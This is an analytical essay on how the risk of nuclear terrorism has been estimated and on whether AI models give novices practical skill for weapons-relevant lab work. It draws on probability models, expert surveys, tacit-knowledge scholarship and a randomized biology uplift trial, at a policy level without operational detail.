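The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task. Mueller notes that his list could have been longer, because some entries combine several tasks. If he had split each entry in two and kept even odds, the chance would have fallen from one in a million to one in a trillion, although the terrorists' task would have been the same. An analyst who splits a step should raise the odds for each half, but people who say "fifty-fifty" about anything uncertain will not do that.

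Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance that a group will pass a step after passing all the earlier ones. More than half of Mueller's obstacles involve secrecy or loyalty: insiders must not talk, smugglers must resist the reward money, and neighbours must not become suspicious. A group that has kept its secret through ten such steps is probably good at keeping secrets, so its odds at the eleventh should be better than average.

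Differences between groups can greatly change the estimate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one group in ten has a 95 percent chance of success at each of twenty steps, while the other nine have a 45 percent chance. The average chance at each step is 50 percent, which would imply about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all twenty. But the most able group completes them 36 percent of the time, so a group picked at random has a 3.6 percent chance, almost 40,000 times as high.

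Dependence between the steps can also hurt the terrorists. Recruiting more specialists improves a group's skills but adds people who might talk. A theft that the authorities notice quickly makes every later step harder. But secrecy, loyalty and competence help at so many of the steps that multiplying their probabilities as if the steps were independent probably underestimates the chance of success.

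The chain also assumes that one failure ends the attempt. An arrest would, but a group that cannot find a seller in one country can look in another. If a group with even odds at each step could try every step twice, its chance would rise to 75 percent per step and about 0.3 percent overall, more than 3,000 times the original figure.

Downes and Hobbs trace this method to engineering, where analysts use such chains, called event trees, to estimate the reliability of nuclear reactors. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but terrorists change their plans in response to new defenses. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings declined, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people. Bunn accepts that groups might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, but his model cannot represent this.

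They also argue that the models take as inputs what they should help to explain. To estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst must already understand the group's aims, resources and view of its chances. The US National Research Council made the same criticism of event trees for bioterrorism.

A similar problem arises if someone uses these models to find the protective effect of a barrier, meaning how many times likelier the harm would be without it. In Bunn's model, if any group that had the material were certain to succeed in making the bomb, the yearly risk would rise from 3.4 to 8.7 percent, so the difficulty of making the bomb has a protective effect of about 2.5. That is just 1 divided by the 0.4 chance of success that Bunn assumed. For the same reason, every obstacle in Mueller's chain has a protective effect of exactly 2 when the odds are even.

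### Asking the experts

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on weapons and national security. The 85 who replied included former cabinet members, diplomats and scientists. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported that their average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 29.2 percent, and the median was 20 percent.

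The average almost exactly matches Bunn's result, but Bunn attributes the match to chance. The figures also measure different things, because Lugar's question covered attacks by governments as well as by terrorists. Still, 79 percent of the experts thought terrorists were the more likely attackers.

The answers ranged from zero to 100 percent. Four experts considered an attack certain, and their answers account for about five percentage points of the average. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that suspiciously many answers fell between 50 and 59 percent. On the ten-year nuclear question, about 16 percent of respondents chose a figure in that range, compared with about 1 percent in the forties and 1 percent in the sixties. Many of that 16 percent probably answered 50, which people often say when they have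 no idea.

The sample was not neutral either. Lugar had helped to create the American programme that secured and dismantled Soviet weapons, and he chose experts whose opinions he respected. Four-fifths of them thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar's experts clearly overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was six new nuclear states within twenty years, but only North Korea has become one.

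Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but few who cited it took notice. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it. Only 14 criticised it outright, and another 15 raised doubts but used the numbers anyway. In an appendix to the study, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce some of the citations, several of which misreport the survey. One headline gave a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act, but 70 percent was Lugar's upper estimate for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks combined. An academic paper described an attack "somewhere in the world" as an attack on the United States.

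According to Downes and Hobbs, experts have put the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism anywhere from one in three billion to more than one in two, but neither figure was originally a yearly one. The low figure comes from an earlier paper by Mueller. It is about the chance of overcoming twenty obstacles with one-in-three odds at each, so it applies to a single attempt. The high figure comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard professor of government, whose 2004 book called an attack "more likely than not" within a decade. A 51 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year.

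The highest estimate actually expressed as a yearly chance seems to be the physicist Richard Garwin's. Mueller reports that in 2007 Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. Even with these corrections, the highest estimate is several hundred million times the lowest.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", the geographer John Adams's term for a risk with so little relevant experience behind it that no expert can give a meaningful probability. By contrast, people can see the risk of a hot stove for themselves, and scientists can measure the risk of cholera. Downes and Hobbs would keep the models but use them to organise discussion and find where analysts disagree.

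Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear terrorism, and the expected loss depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk they use. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1 percent risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. With Mueller's even odds at each step and six attempts, the expected loss would be about $23 million. Allison (2018) writes in *Nuclear Terrorism* that it does not matter much whether the chance is 51 or 15 percent, because the consequences would be so terrible. That is true of those two figures but not of the whole range that experts have published, since a government that accepted Mueller's figure could reasonably cancel many of the programmes Allison wants.

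### Eighty quiet years

The absence of attacks is itself evidence about the risk. About eighty years have passed since the first nuclear weapons without a terrorist nuclear attack. To find the highest risk that fits this record, statisticians ask what yearly probability *r* would make eighty quiet years so unlikely that they had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *r*)^80 = 0.05, so *r* = 0.037.

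At 95 percent confidence, the record is consistent with a risk of up to 3.7 percent a year, or about 31 percent a decade. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Bunn's 29 percent a decade is just below the limit, but a risk of one in a million would also fit the record.

Even this limit is probably too low, because the calculation assumes the risk was the same every year. Bunn thinks there may have been no group both willing and able to attempt nuclear terrorism before the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to form. If so, there were no attacks in the first four decades because nobody was trying, and those years are little evidence of how hard the task is. If we count only from 1988, the upper limit doubles to about 7.6 percent a year, or 55 percent a decade.

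Counting attempts instead of years gives an even looser limit. If six serious attempts had all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 39 percent. With three failed attempts, it could be as high as 63 percent.

Years without an attack can also help show which of two forecasts is more likely to be right. If Bunn's figure was right and the risk stayed the same, the twenty years since he published it had about a 50 percent chance of passing without an attack, whereas they were almost certain to do so if the risk was close to zero. The absence of an attack therefore favours a near-zero risk by two to one. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2006 should now give Bunn's a one in three chance of being right, which is too high to rule it out.

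The same comparison works for the other forecasts, and some of them do much worse:

| Forecast | Risk | Years without an attack | Chance of those quiet years if the forecast was right | Odds in favour of near-zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 20% a year | 19 | 1.4% | 70 to 1 |
| Allison, 2004 and 2018 | 51% a decade | 20 | 24% | 4 to 1 |
| Bunn, 2006 | 29% a decade | 20 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
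| Median in Lugar's survey, 2005 | 20% a decade | 21 | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |

Garwin's estimate was almost certainly too high for the period as a whole, but it is less clear whether Allison's was. Allison bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014. After losing, he repeated the forecast for the decade ending in 2024, and no attack happened then either. He compares the first decade to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, and argues that only a lifetime of decades without an attack could prove his estimate wrong. He is right if proof requires a record that would be less than 5 percent likely under his estimate, since that would take five decades without an attack. But the two decades so far are already a reason to trust his forecast less.

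Booker and colleagues judge the experts in Lugar's survey more harshly, saying that with good foresight most of them would have put the risk at 10 percent or less. This goes too far, because a forecast of 20 percent can be sound even if the event doesn't happen. In an illustrative calculation, the same researchers updated the survey's average to account for the years without an attack, and it fell only from 29 to 23 percent. The experts look worse when all four kinds of weapon are considered together. Lugar read their answers as implying up to a 70 percent chance of at least one such attack within ten years, and none occurred.

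Security measures may partly explain why there has been no nuclear terrorist attack. Allison lists the killing or capture of most of al-Qaeda's leaders, the complete removal of weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and the closure or conversion of more than fifty civilian reactors that had used highly enriched uranium. Suppose such measures had cut the risk from Bunn's figure to 14 percent a decade from the start. The chance of two decades without an attack would then have been 74 percent, and the absence of an attack would be almost no evidence for or against his original figure. Allison thinks other changes raised the risk, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia after 2014.

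This explanation can be used to defend almost any forecast. Allison's 2004 prediction applied only if the world stayed on its "current path", and Mueller asks who could ever say exactly what that path was. The explanation works less well for the second prediction, which Allison made in 2018, after most of the measures on his list were in place. He knew about all of them and still put the chance at 51 percent or more.

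### Was the difficulty luck?

Bomb material was scarce throughout the years without a nuclear terrorist attack. Lugar's report calls fissile material "virtually impossible for terrorists to create themselves", and both Bunn and Mueller begin their chains with getting it from someone who already has it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", where physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can release nuclear energy with a few cheap and common materials instead. Governments could not have guarded the ingredients, and one angry person could have destroyed a city.

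Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physics, not policy. Bostrom points out that nobody could have known this before scientists investigated the atom, so in that sense the difficulty was luck. Policy has helped keep the material for weapons scarce, since governments guard their stocks and have removed uranium from poorly protected sites. But they could do this only because the material is so hard to make that a few states and companies produce all of it.

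Bostrom's question about the protective effect concerns *q*, the chance of harm without the barrier, which nobody can estimate from the years without an attack. It would depend mostly on how many people want to destroy a city. As an illustration, if destroying a city were easy and one person in a hundred million did it each year, there would be about eighty attacks a year, more than 2,000 times the rate in Bunn's model. Neither Bunn's two groups nor Mueller's twenty obstacles help to check that one-in-a-hundred-million guess, because both describe a world in which an attack requires an organisation, which most people who want to kill do not have.

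A possible objection to all reasoning from quiet years is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived to be counted. Nobody could look back on an event that killed everyone. People would find a clean record whether the risk had been high or low, so they could not infer the risk from it. This is a serious problem for estimates of human extinction.

This bias matters little for nuclear terrorism, because a bomb in one city would leave nearly everyone else alive to record it, as the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. It would matter more if terrorist attacks often set off a war that ended civilisation. But even if one attack in ten did so and left nobody to study the question, the effect would be small. Under Bunn's estimate, the chance that surviving observers would see twenty years without an attack would rise from 50 to about 53 percent, and the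 odds in favour of near-zero risk would fall from 2:1 to 1.9:1.

The bias does more to weaken a different conclusion, that dangerous technologies generally turn out to be hard to use. If nuclear weapons had been easy to use, far fewer people might be alive today to observe it. The difficulty of using them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how the next discovery will turn out, and even without the bias it would be evidence from only one technology.

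## Can AI supply the skills that written instructions leave out?

A task can become easier after people have learned how to do it, as PCR did once machines took over the handwork. Experts disagree about whether AI models will similarly make weapons easier to build.

People who think the danger is exaggerated often argue that building a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which documents leave out and people can get only by practice or from others who have it. They conclude that an AI model cannot supply this knowledge, because the text it produces is just another document.

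The weakest step in the argument is comparing an AI model to a document. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer follow-up questions, look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what to change. Whether that is enough to supply the missing skills depends on why the documents left them out.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he asked how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part in that community's life.

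Relational knowledge stays tacit for ordinary reasons. According to Collins in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, people keep secrets, and experts may not realise what a beginner needs to know. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a laser that illustrates the second reason. Builders who worked from circuit diagrams put one heavy component on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the component upside down above the laser. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but builders could copy the arrangement without knowing why it helped. The explanation became widely known only later.

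A model could probably supply much of this kind of knowledge. A beginner could send it a photograph of the bench, which would show the long wire even if the beginner did not mention it. But the model would need to have read why the wire's length matters or be able to work it out. Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge first circulates in conversation among small groups of experts, which models have no access to. They also think models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more down.

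Recent research has weakened their claim about cleverness, but their point about conversation is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025), cites research in which models produced new proofs and algorithms. A reader can check a proof on the page, but a model cannot work out by reasoning alone what a closed group of experts has noticed in hands-on work and never published. This limit matters most for weapons laboratories, which keep their experience secret.

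A person has to acquire somatic knowledge through their own practice. A model can describe a movement and judge the result from a photograph, which may reduce the number of failed attempts. Collins thinks scientists could in principle describe such skills fully, but that our bodies stop us from using the description. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly and a rider might have time to follow written rules for balancing. A robot has a different body, so it might be able to use instructions that a person cannot.

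Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind to put into words. He once sent gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper by a physics professor that challenged the standard way of detecting the waves. They recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and something about the style was wrong. They had learned to make such judgements through years of contact with colleagues. Collins also says that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

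Someone trying to misuse biology would need judgement of this kind to know which published results to trust and when a product is good enough. Collins and Thorne expect models to answer well where experts have reached a consensus and poorly where they have not. This limit is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants a reliable method does not need the research frontier. Collins and Thorne describe molecular biology as "hypernormal", meaning that its practitioners agree so fully on procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not contribute. They add that even such a science depends on tacit knowledge.

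All three kinds usually occur together, so even if a model solves a beginner's relational problems, the project may still get stuck on a manual skill or on a judgement the beginner does not know to make.

### The case that the barrier is weaker than assumed

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers are wrong to be reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. By their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has put it into words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia. They divide what looks like a single skill into separate abilities and argue that a model may be able to give written guidance on each.

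Their historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training but taught himself complex technical work from the internet. His notes show that, beyond following instructions, he chose between alternatives, dealt with practical constraints and repeatedly worked out why something had failed.

Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined person can learn complex practical work without a teacher. It does not show how often this happens, because people who try and give up rarely leave a record. Breivik succeeded without a chatbot, so a model would have added little to his chance of success. AI would make more difference to someone who would otherwise have given up after the first few failures.

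Brent and McKelvey also discussed a multi-step laboratory task involving a virus with three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The conversations show that the models could describe the work, but not that a beginner could have done it.

Dividing a skill into parts also assumes that nothing is lost in the division. Someone who had read an accurate paragraph about each part of riding a bicycle would still not be able to ride one. The assumption is reasonable for relational knowledge, which is where Brent and McKelvey's case is strongest. They want developers to build tests around the full set of abilities a project needs, and such tests would be useful even if they are wrong about how much protection remains.

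### Why instructions have to be adapted

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this kind of argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Her first objection is that no protocol works unchanged everywhere. Laboratories differ in their water, equipment, supplies and staff, and users have to adjust the protocol to these conditions.

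Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took five years to achieve production. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same pattern in Britain's attempt to copy the American atomic bomb.

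The factory staff at Stepnogorsk had documents and then visits from the designers. A conversational model falls somewhere between the two. It can adapt its advice to local conditions, but only to those the user reports, and a beginner may not know which conditions matter. The designers could notice things that the staff would not have thought to mention. Photographs give a model some of this advantage, but a picture does not show whether the water is suitable.

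Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that beginners cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong. This is a serious problem if a mistake shows up only months later, but less so if the user can quickly see that a step has failed and ask again.

Her second objection is that her opponents define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that better tools can put into words. In her account, it includes personal skills, some of them unconscious, which people pass on only by working side by side for a long time. It also includes communal knowledge that no single member of a team fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations hold it too, in habits and ways of dividing work that help or hinder learning.

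Earlier research supports her point about organisations. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that the success of the American and Soviet biological programmes depended on their management, structure and social environment. The same factors held back the smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, add that each stage of a programme, from research to large-scale production, needs different people in different teams.

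Marris and her colleagues also found that none of six influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity used the term "tacit knowledge". The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, did discuss tacit knowledge, and wrote that online communities were helping people pass it on. Marris and her colleagues see this as redefining an inconvenient idea. But if much of the missing knowledge is relational, the secretariat was partly right. In 2014, Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge, but that ignoring what remained distorted the picture of the threat.

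Much of the disagreement between Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and RAND's Brent and McKelvey therefore arises because they address different parts of the task. Brent and McKelvey may be right that a model can guide one person through a laboratory procedure, and she may also be right that a working weapon needs much more. Her evidence comes mostly from large programmes, so her argument is the better guide to those, but it is less clear how far it applies to a small group with modest aims. If AI let one person do work that used to need a team, that person would have less need of communal knowledge. The historical cases can't test this, because none of those programmes had AI.

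### Hiding a nuclear programme

The dispute over nuclear weapons is more about states than individuals. Allison and Herzog treat nuclear proliferation as a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They put AI mainly in the first group, because it might replace scarce specialists and, with tools such as 3D printing, make a weapons programme smaller and harder to detect.

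The model scores concealment and detection separately. The concealment score starts at 20, rises almost exponentially at first, and then levels off at 120. The detection score starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. When the scores are equal, a secret programme has roughly an even chance of being caught. That chance falls to a minimum of 10 percent when concealment is far ahead.

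They assume that governments start 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. This represents about ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5 percent chance of trying in a given year. Combining the attempts with the chance of escaping detection gives *R*, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. If attempts happen independently, the chance of having none is e^(−*R*), so the chance of at least one is

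*P* = 1 − e^(−*R*).

With *R* = 0.17, for example, *P* is 0.16. The scenarios differ in how fast the concealment score grows. Allison and Herzog also calculate what happens if easier concealment tempts more states to try, and what happens if governments invest in three much larger improvements in detection. The number of years in the lead follows from their formulas:

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time | Years of the ten in which concealment leads | *R* | *P* | *P* if more states are tempted | *P* with better detection |
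|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 3.7 | 0.17 | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 5.6 | 0.26 | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 8.9 | 0.40 | 33% | 76% | 32% |

Once concealment is clearly ahead of detection, nine in ten attempts escape detection, which adds 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to *R* each year. Multiplying 0.045 by the number of years concealment leads gives almost exactly the published values of *R*. Even if concealment led for the whole decade, *R* would be only 0.45 and *P* about 36 percent, however powerful AI became. The highest result, 76 percent, also depends on the assumption that the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold. That assumption is a guess about what governments want, which forecasters of proliferation have often got wrong.

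Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The rate of attempts has some historical support, because outsiders have discovered two new secret programmes since 1991, or about 0.06 a year. The scores of 20 and 50 are not measurements. With that starting gap, the formula makes detection almost certain, but inspectors missed most of Iraq's programme before 1991. The seven-month doubling time is based on how fast some AI capabilities have improved, and there is no evidence that the ability to hide an enrichment plant would improve at the same rate. Allison and Herzog say their model is meant to structure analysis, not to predict.

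The model also counts any programme that escapes detection as a breakout, even if it never produces a weapon. Only three of the ten projects that Hymans dates after 1970 succeeded. If undetected attempts succeeded at the same rate, the chance of a secret bomb in the first scenario would fall from 16 to 5 percent. AI might raise that rate by supplying missing skills, but the model does not represent this effect separately. Allison and Herzog suggest that, in the worst case, AI models could soon rival whole teams of weapon designers, especially by compressing tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025), which they cite, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, but this claim is about the hidden structure behind a model's answers, not the skill of making a part.

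Two of their conclusions about detection need correcting. In the slowest scenario, investing in better detection mostly delays the risk. It appears to remove 98 percent of the risk within the ten years, but on their own assumptions concealment overtakes detection about four months later. In the fastest scenarios, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the risk by only about 6 percent under their formula, not by half as they write.

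Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on proliferation, because the obstacles that slowed Khan's customers would slow the users of new tools too. He thinks that, at first glance, AI favours detection. It might help a state prototype centrifuge parts, but it could also help others find the workshop or spot anomalies in satellite images. He does not assume that detection will go smoothly, because one attempt to find signs of proliferation in news articles missed known cases, and states could use faked images as cover. 3D printing does not make everything easier to hide either, since a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges.

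Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's historical cases concern hardware, whereas AI is a general tool that many people already know how to use. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of the country's military drone operations. This comparison supports Montgomery's argument more than theirs, because the hobbyists had already handled drones, just as many recruits at Los Alamos had already built radios. Using a chatbot gives people practice at asking questions but not at making centrifuges.

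Montgomery's use of history also has a gap, because Khan's customers received plans without the designers' reasons for them, and a model might reconstruct some of those reasons. He also expects governments to tighten controls after each surprise, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. That worked when a programme took decades, but it would work less well if the technology changed faster than governments could agree on new rules.

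For terrorists, the main obstacle is still getting nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that malicious people are held back mainly by a lack of access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than by a lack of dangerous knowledge. It says AI could accelerate existing threats by helping someone plan a theft or deceive the staff of a nuclear site.

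This fits the history of nuclear terrorism, but the Forum's workshops could not have properly tested the opposite view. They focused on theft and sabotage and deliberately left out weapons development, because assessing it requires classified information. Even there, they identified a way AI could weaken a barrier without teaching anyone a skill. The civilian nuclear industry has long published a good deal about its operations, which was safer when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. A model can now do that work quickly.

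### When machines do the laboratory work

Biology has no equivalent of scarce fissile material, so the need for practical skill is a more important barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. AI could reduce that need without teaching anyone the skill, if software or machines did the work instead.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software, have begun to take over some of the computer work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biology programs. The agents managed the first steps, which could reduce the expertise that users need. Lee and colleagues call for further tests of whether agents can also produce designs. Operating a program is very different from handling living material, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological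 Tools* (2026) describes such programs as part of increasingly automated biological workflows.

Laboratory automation would affect manual skill more directly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models, warned that automation, outsourcing and community laboratories might make equipment and supplies less of a barrier. The warning partly served to defend the test, which measures knowledge, against critics who think equipment is the real obstacle.

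Automation would also weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about local conditions. If two laboratories have the same machines and supplies, instructions that work in one are more likely to work in the other. Automation would help much less with the later stages of a weapons programme, which ordinary research laboratories have no reason to automate. Even in the laboratory, progress might be as uneven as it was with PCR.

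An automated laboratory also has an owner, who can ask what a customer is doing, keep records and refuse the work. Automation could therefore replace the skill barrier with an access barrier, which governments can regulate and test by sending trial orders. This protection would last only while the machines were expensive enough that users had to share them, since people who can buy their own machine, as they can with PCR machines, don't need anyone's permission to use it.

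## What have trials measured about AI help with laboratory skills?

Trials that compare volunteers with and without AI can show whether AI gives people practical skill. The published trials relevant to weapons are in biology, and almost nothing comparable is public for nuclear work.

One reason is that biologists can test skill safely by replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless one, while nuclear researchers have no cheap, harmless substitute for an enrichment plant.

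Secrecy and law rule out much of the remaining testing. As the US government reads the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. Anyone who published designs that volunteers had produced with a chatbot could therefore be prosecuted. The closest precedent for a nuclear trial is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which had no comparison group.

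### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest biology trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI.

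The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught them to use it, and they had to work out which supplies to request. The organisers blocked email and messaging so that the volunteers could not ask an expert. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three.

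Hong and colleagues had assumed much higher rates when they decided how many volunteers to recruit:

| Task | Internet alone, assumed | Internet alone, found | With AI, assumed | With AI, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 59% | 18% | 86% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 19% | 7% | 40% | 5% |

The AI group also did slightly better at the other two tasks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. In the AI group, 82 percent passed the test of measuring liquids, compared with 78 percent of the group with the internet alone. For the RNA task, the figures were 10 and 7 percent.

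Tacit knowledge alone does not explain which tasks the novices found hard. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half the novices managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including AI models, so videos may convey some of what written instructions leave out. Far fewer people could assemble the DNA, and much of the difficulty was in choosing the right pieces and ingredients from a list.

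People who succeeded at one hard task also tended to succeed at another. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about 2 percent of the internet group and 3 percent of the AI group would have done both. In fact, 6.6 and 5.2 percent, respectively, did both and also grew the cells. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against treating such steps as independent, as Mueller did for nuclear terrorism.

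### What a null result leaves open

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The trial also could not show that AI had no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

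Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 to 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. They had planned for 90 percent statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, but they had assumed that 19 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would succeed. With a success rate as low as the one they found, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as took part, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

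In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all is about 86 percent. For the three core tasks combined, the estimate is 1.32. These results suggest a modest gain, though it is quite possible that there was none, and a tripling is unlikely.

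The combined estimate is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more participants had succeeded. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing their data can favour one that finds an effect, even unintentionally. The model also assumes that the effect on one task helps predict the effect on the others, so the AI group's lead in growing cells raises the estimate for the harder tasks, where there is little direct evidence.

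That lead is the clearest sign that AI helped. The AI group grew their cells successfully about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 63 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. Among all 153 participants, the difference fell just short of significance. Since Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and did not adjust for the number of tests, one significant result could still be due to chance.

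Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was also ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than leads on 21 separate tests would be. People reach a late step only by passing the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task carries through to the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, partly funded the trial and might benefit from a reassuring result. To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues published their main measure before the trial began and their statistical analysis plan before they knew which participants had been in which group.

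### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts who need not be experts in the field. Another thirty were biosecurity experts, and seventeen were virologists. The table gives the median forecast of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

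| Forecasters | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know the work best, yet their median forecast for novices without AI was more than four times too high. MacKenzie and Spinardi had worried that weapons designers might exaggerate how much their work depends on tacit knowledge. The virologists erred in the opposite direction, which fits Collins's remark that experts may not realise what a beginner needs to know. Someone who has grown cells for twenty years may have forgotten which parts were once difficult. If so, practitioners could underestimate how well a skill barrier protects society.

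The virologists' forecasts look more accurate on how much AI would add. Their median forecast rose from 30 percent without AI to 40 percent with it, a ratio of about 1.3, which is almost exactly what the trial's combined model estimates for the core tasks. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists may have misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI, though the ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical member of the group believed.

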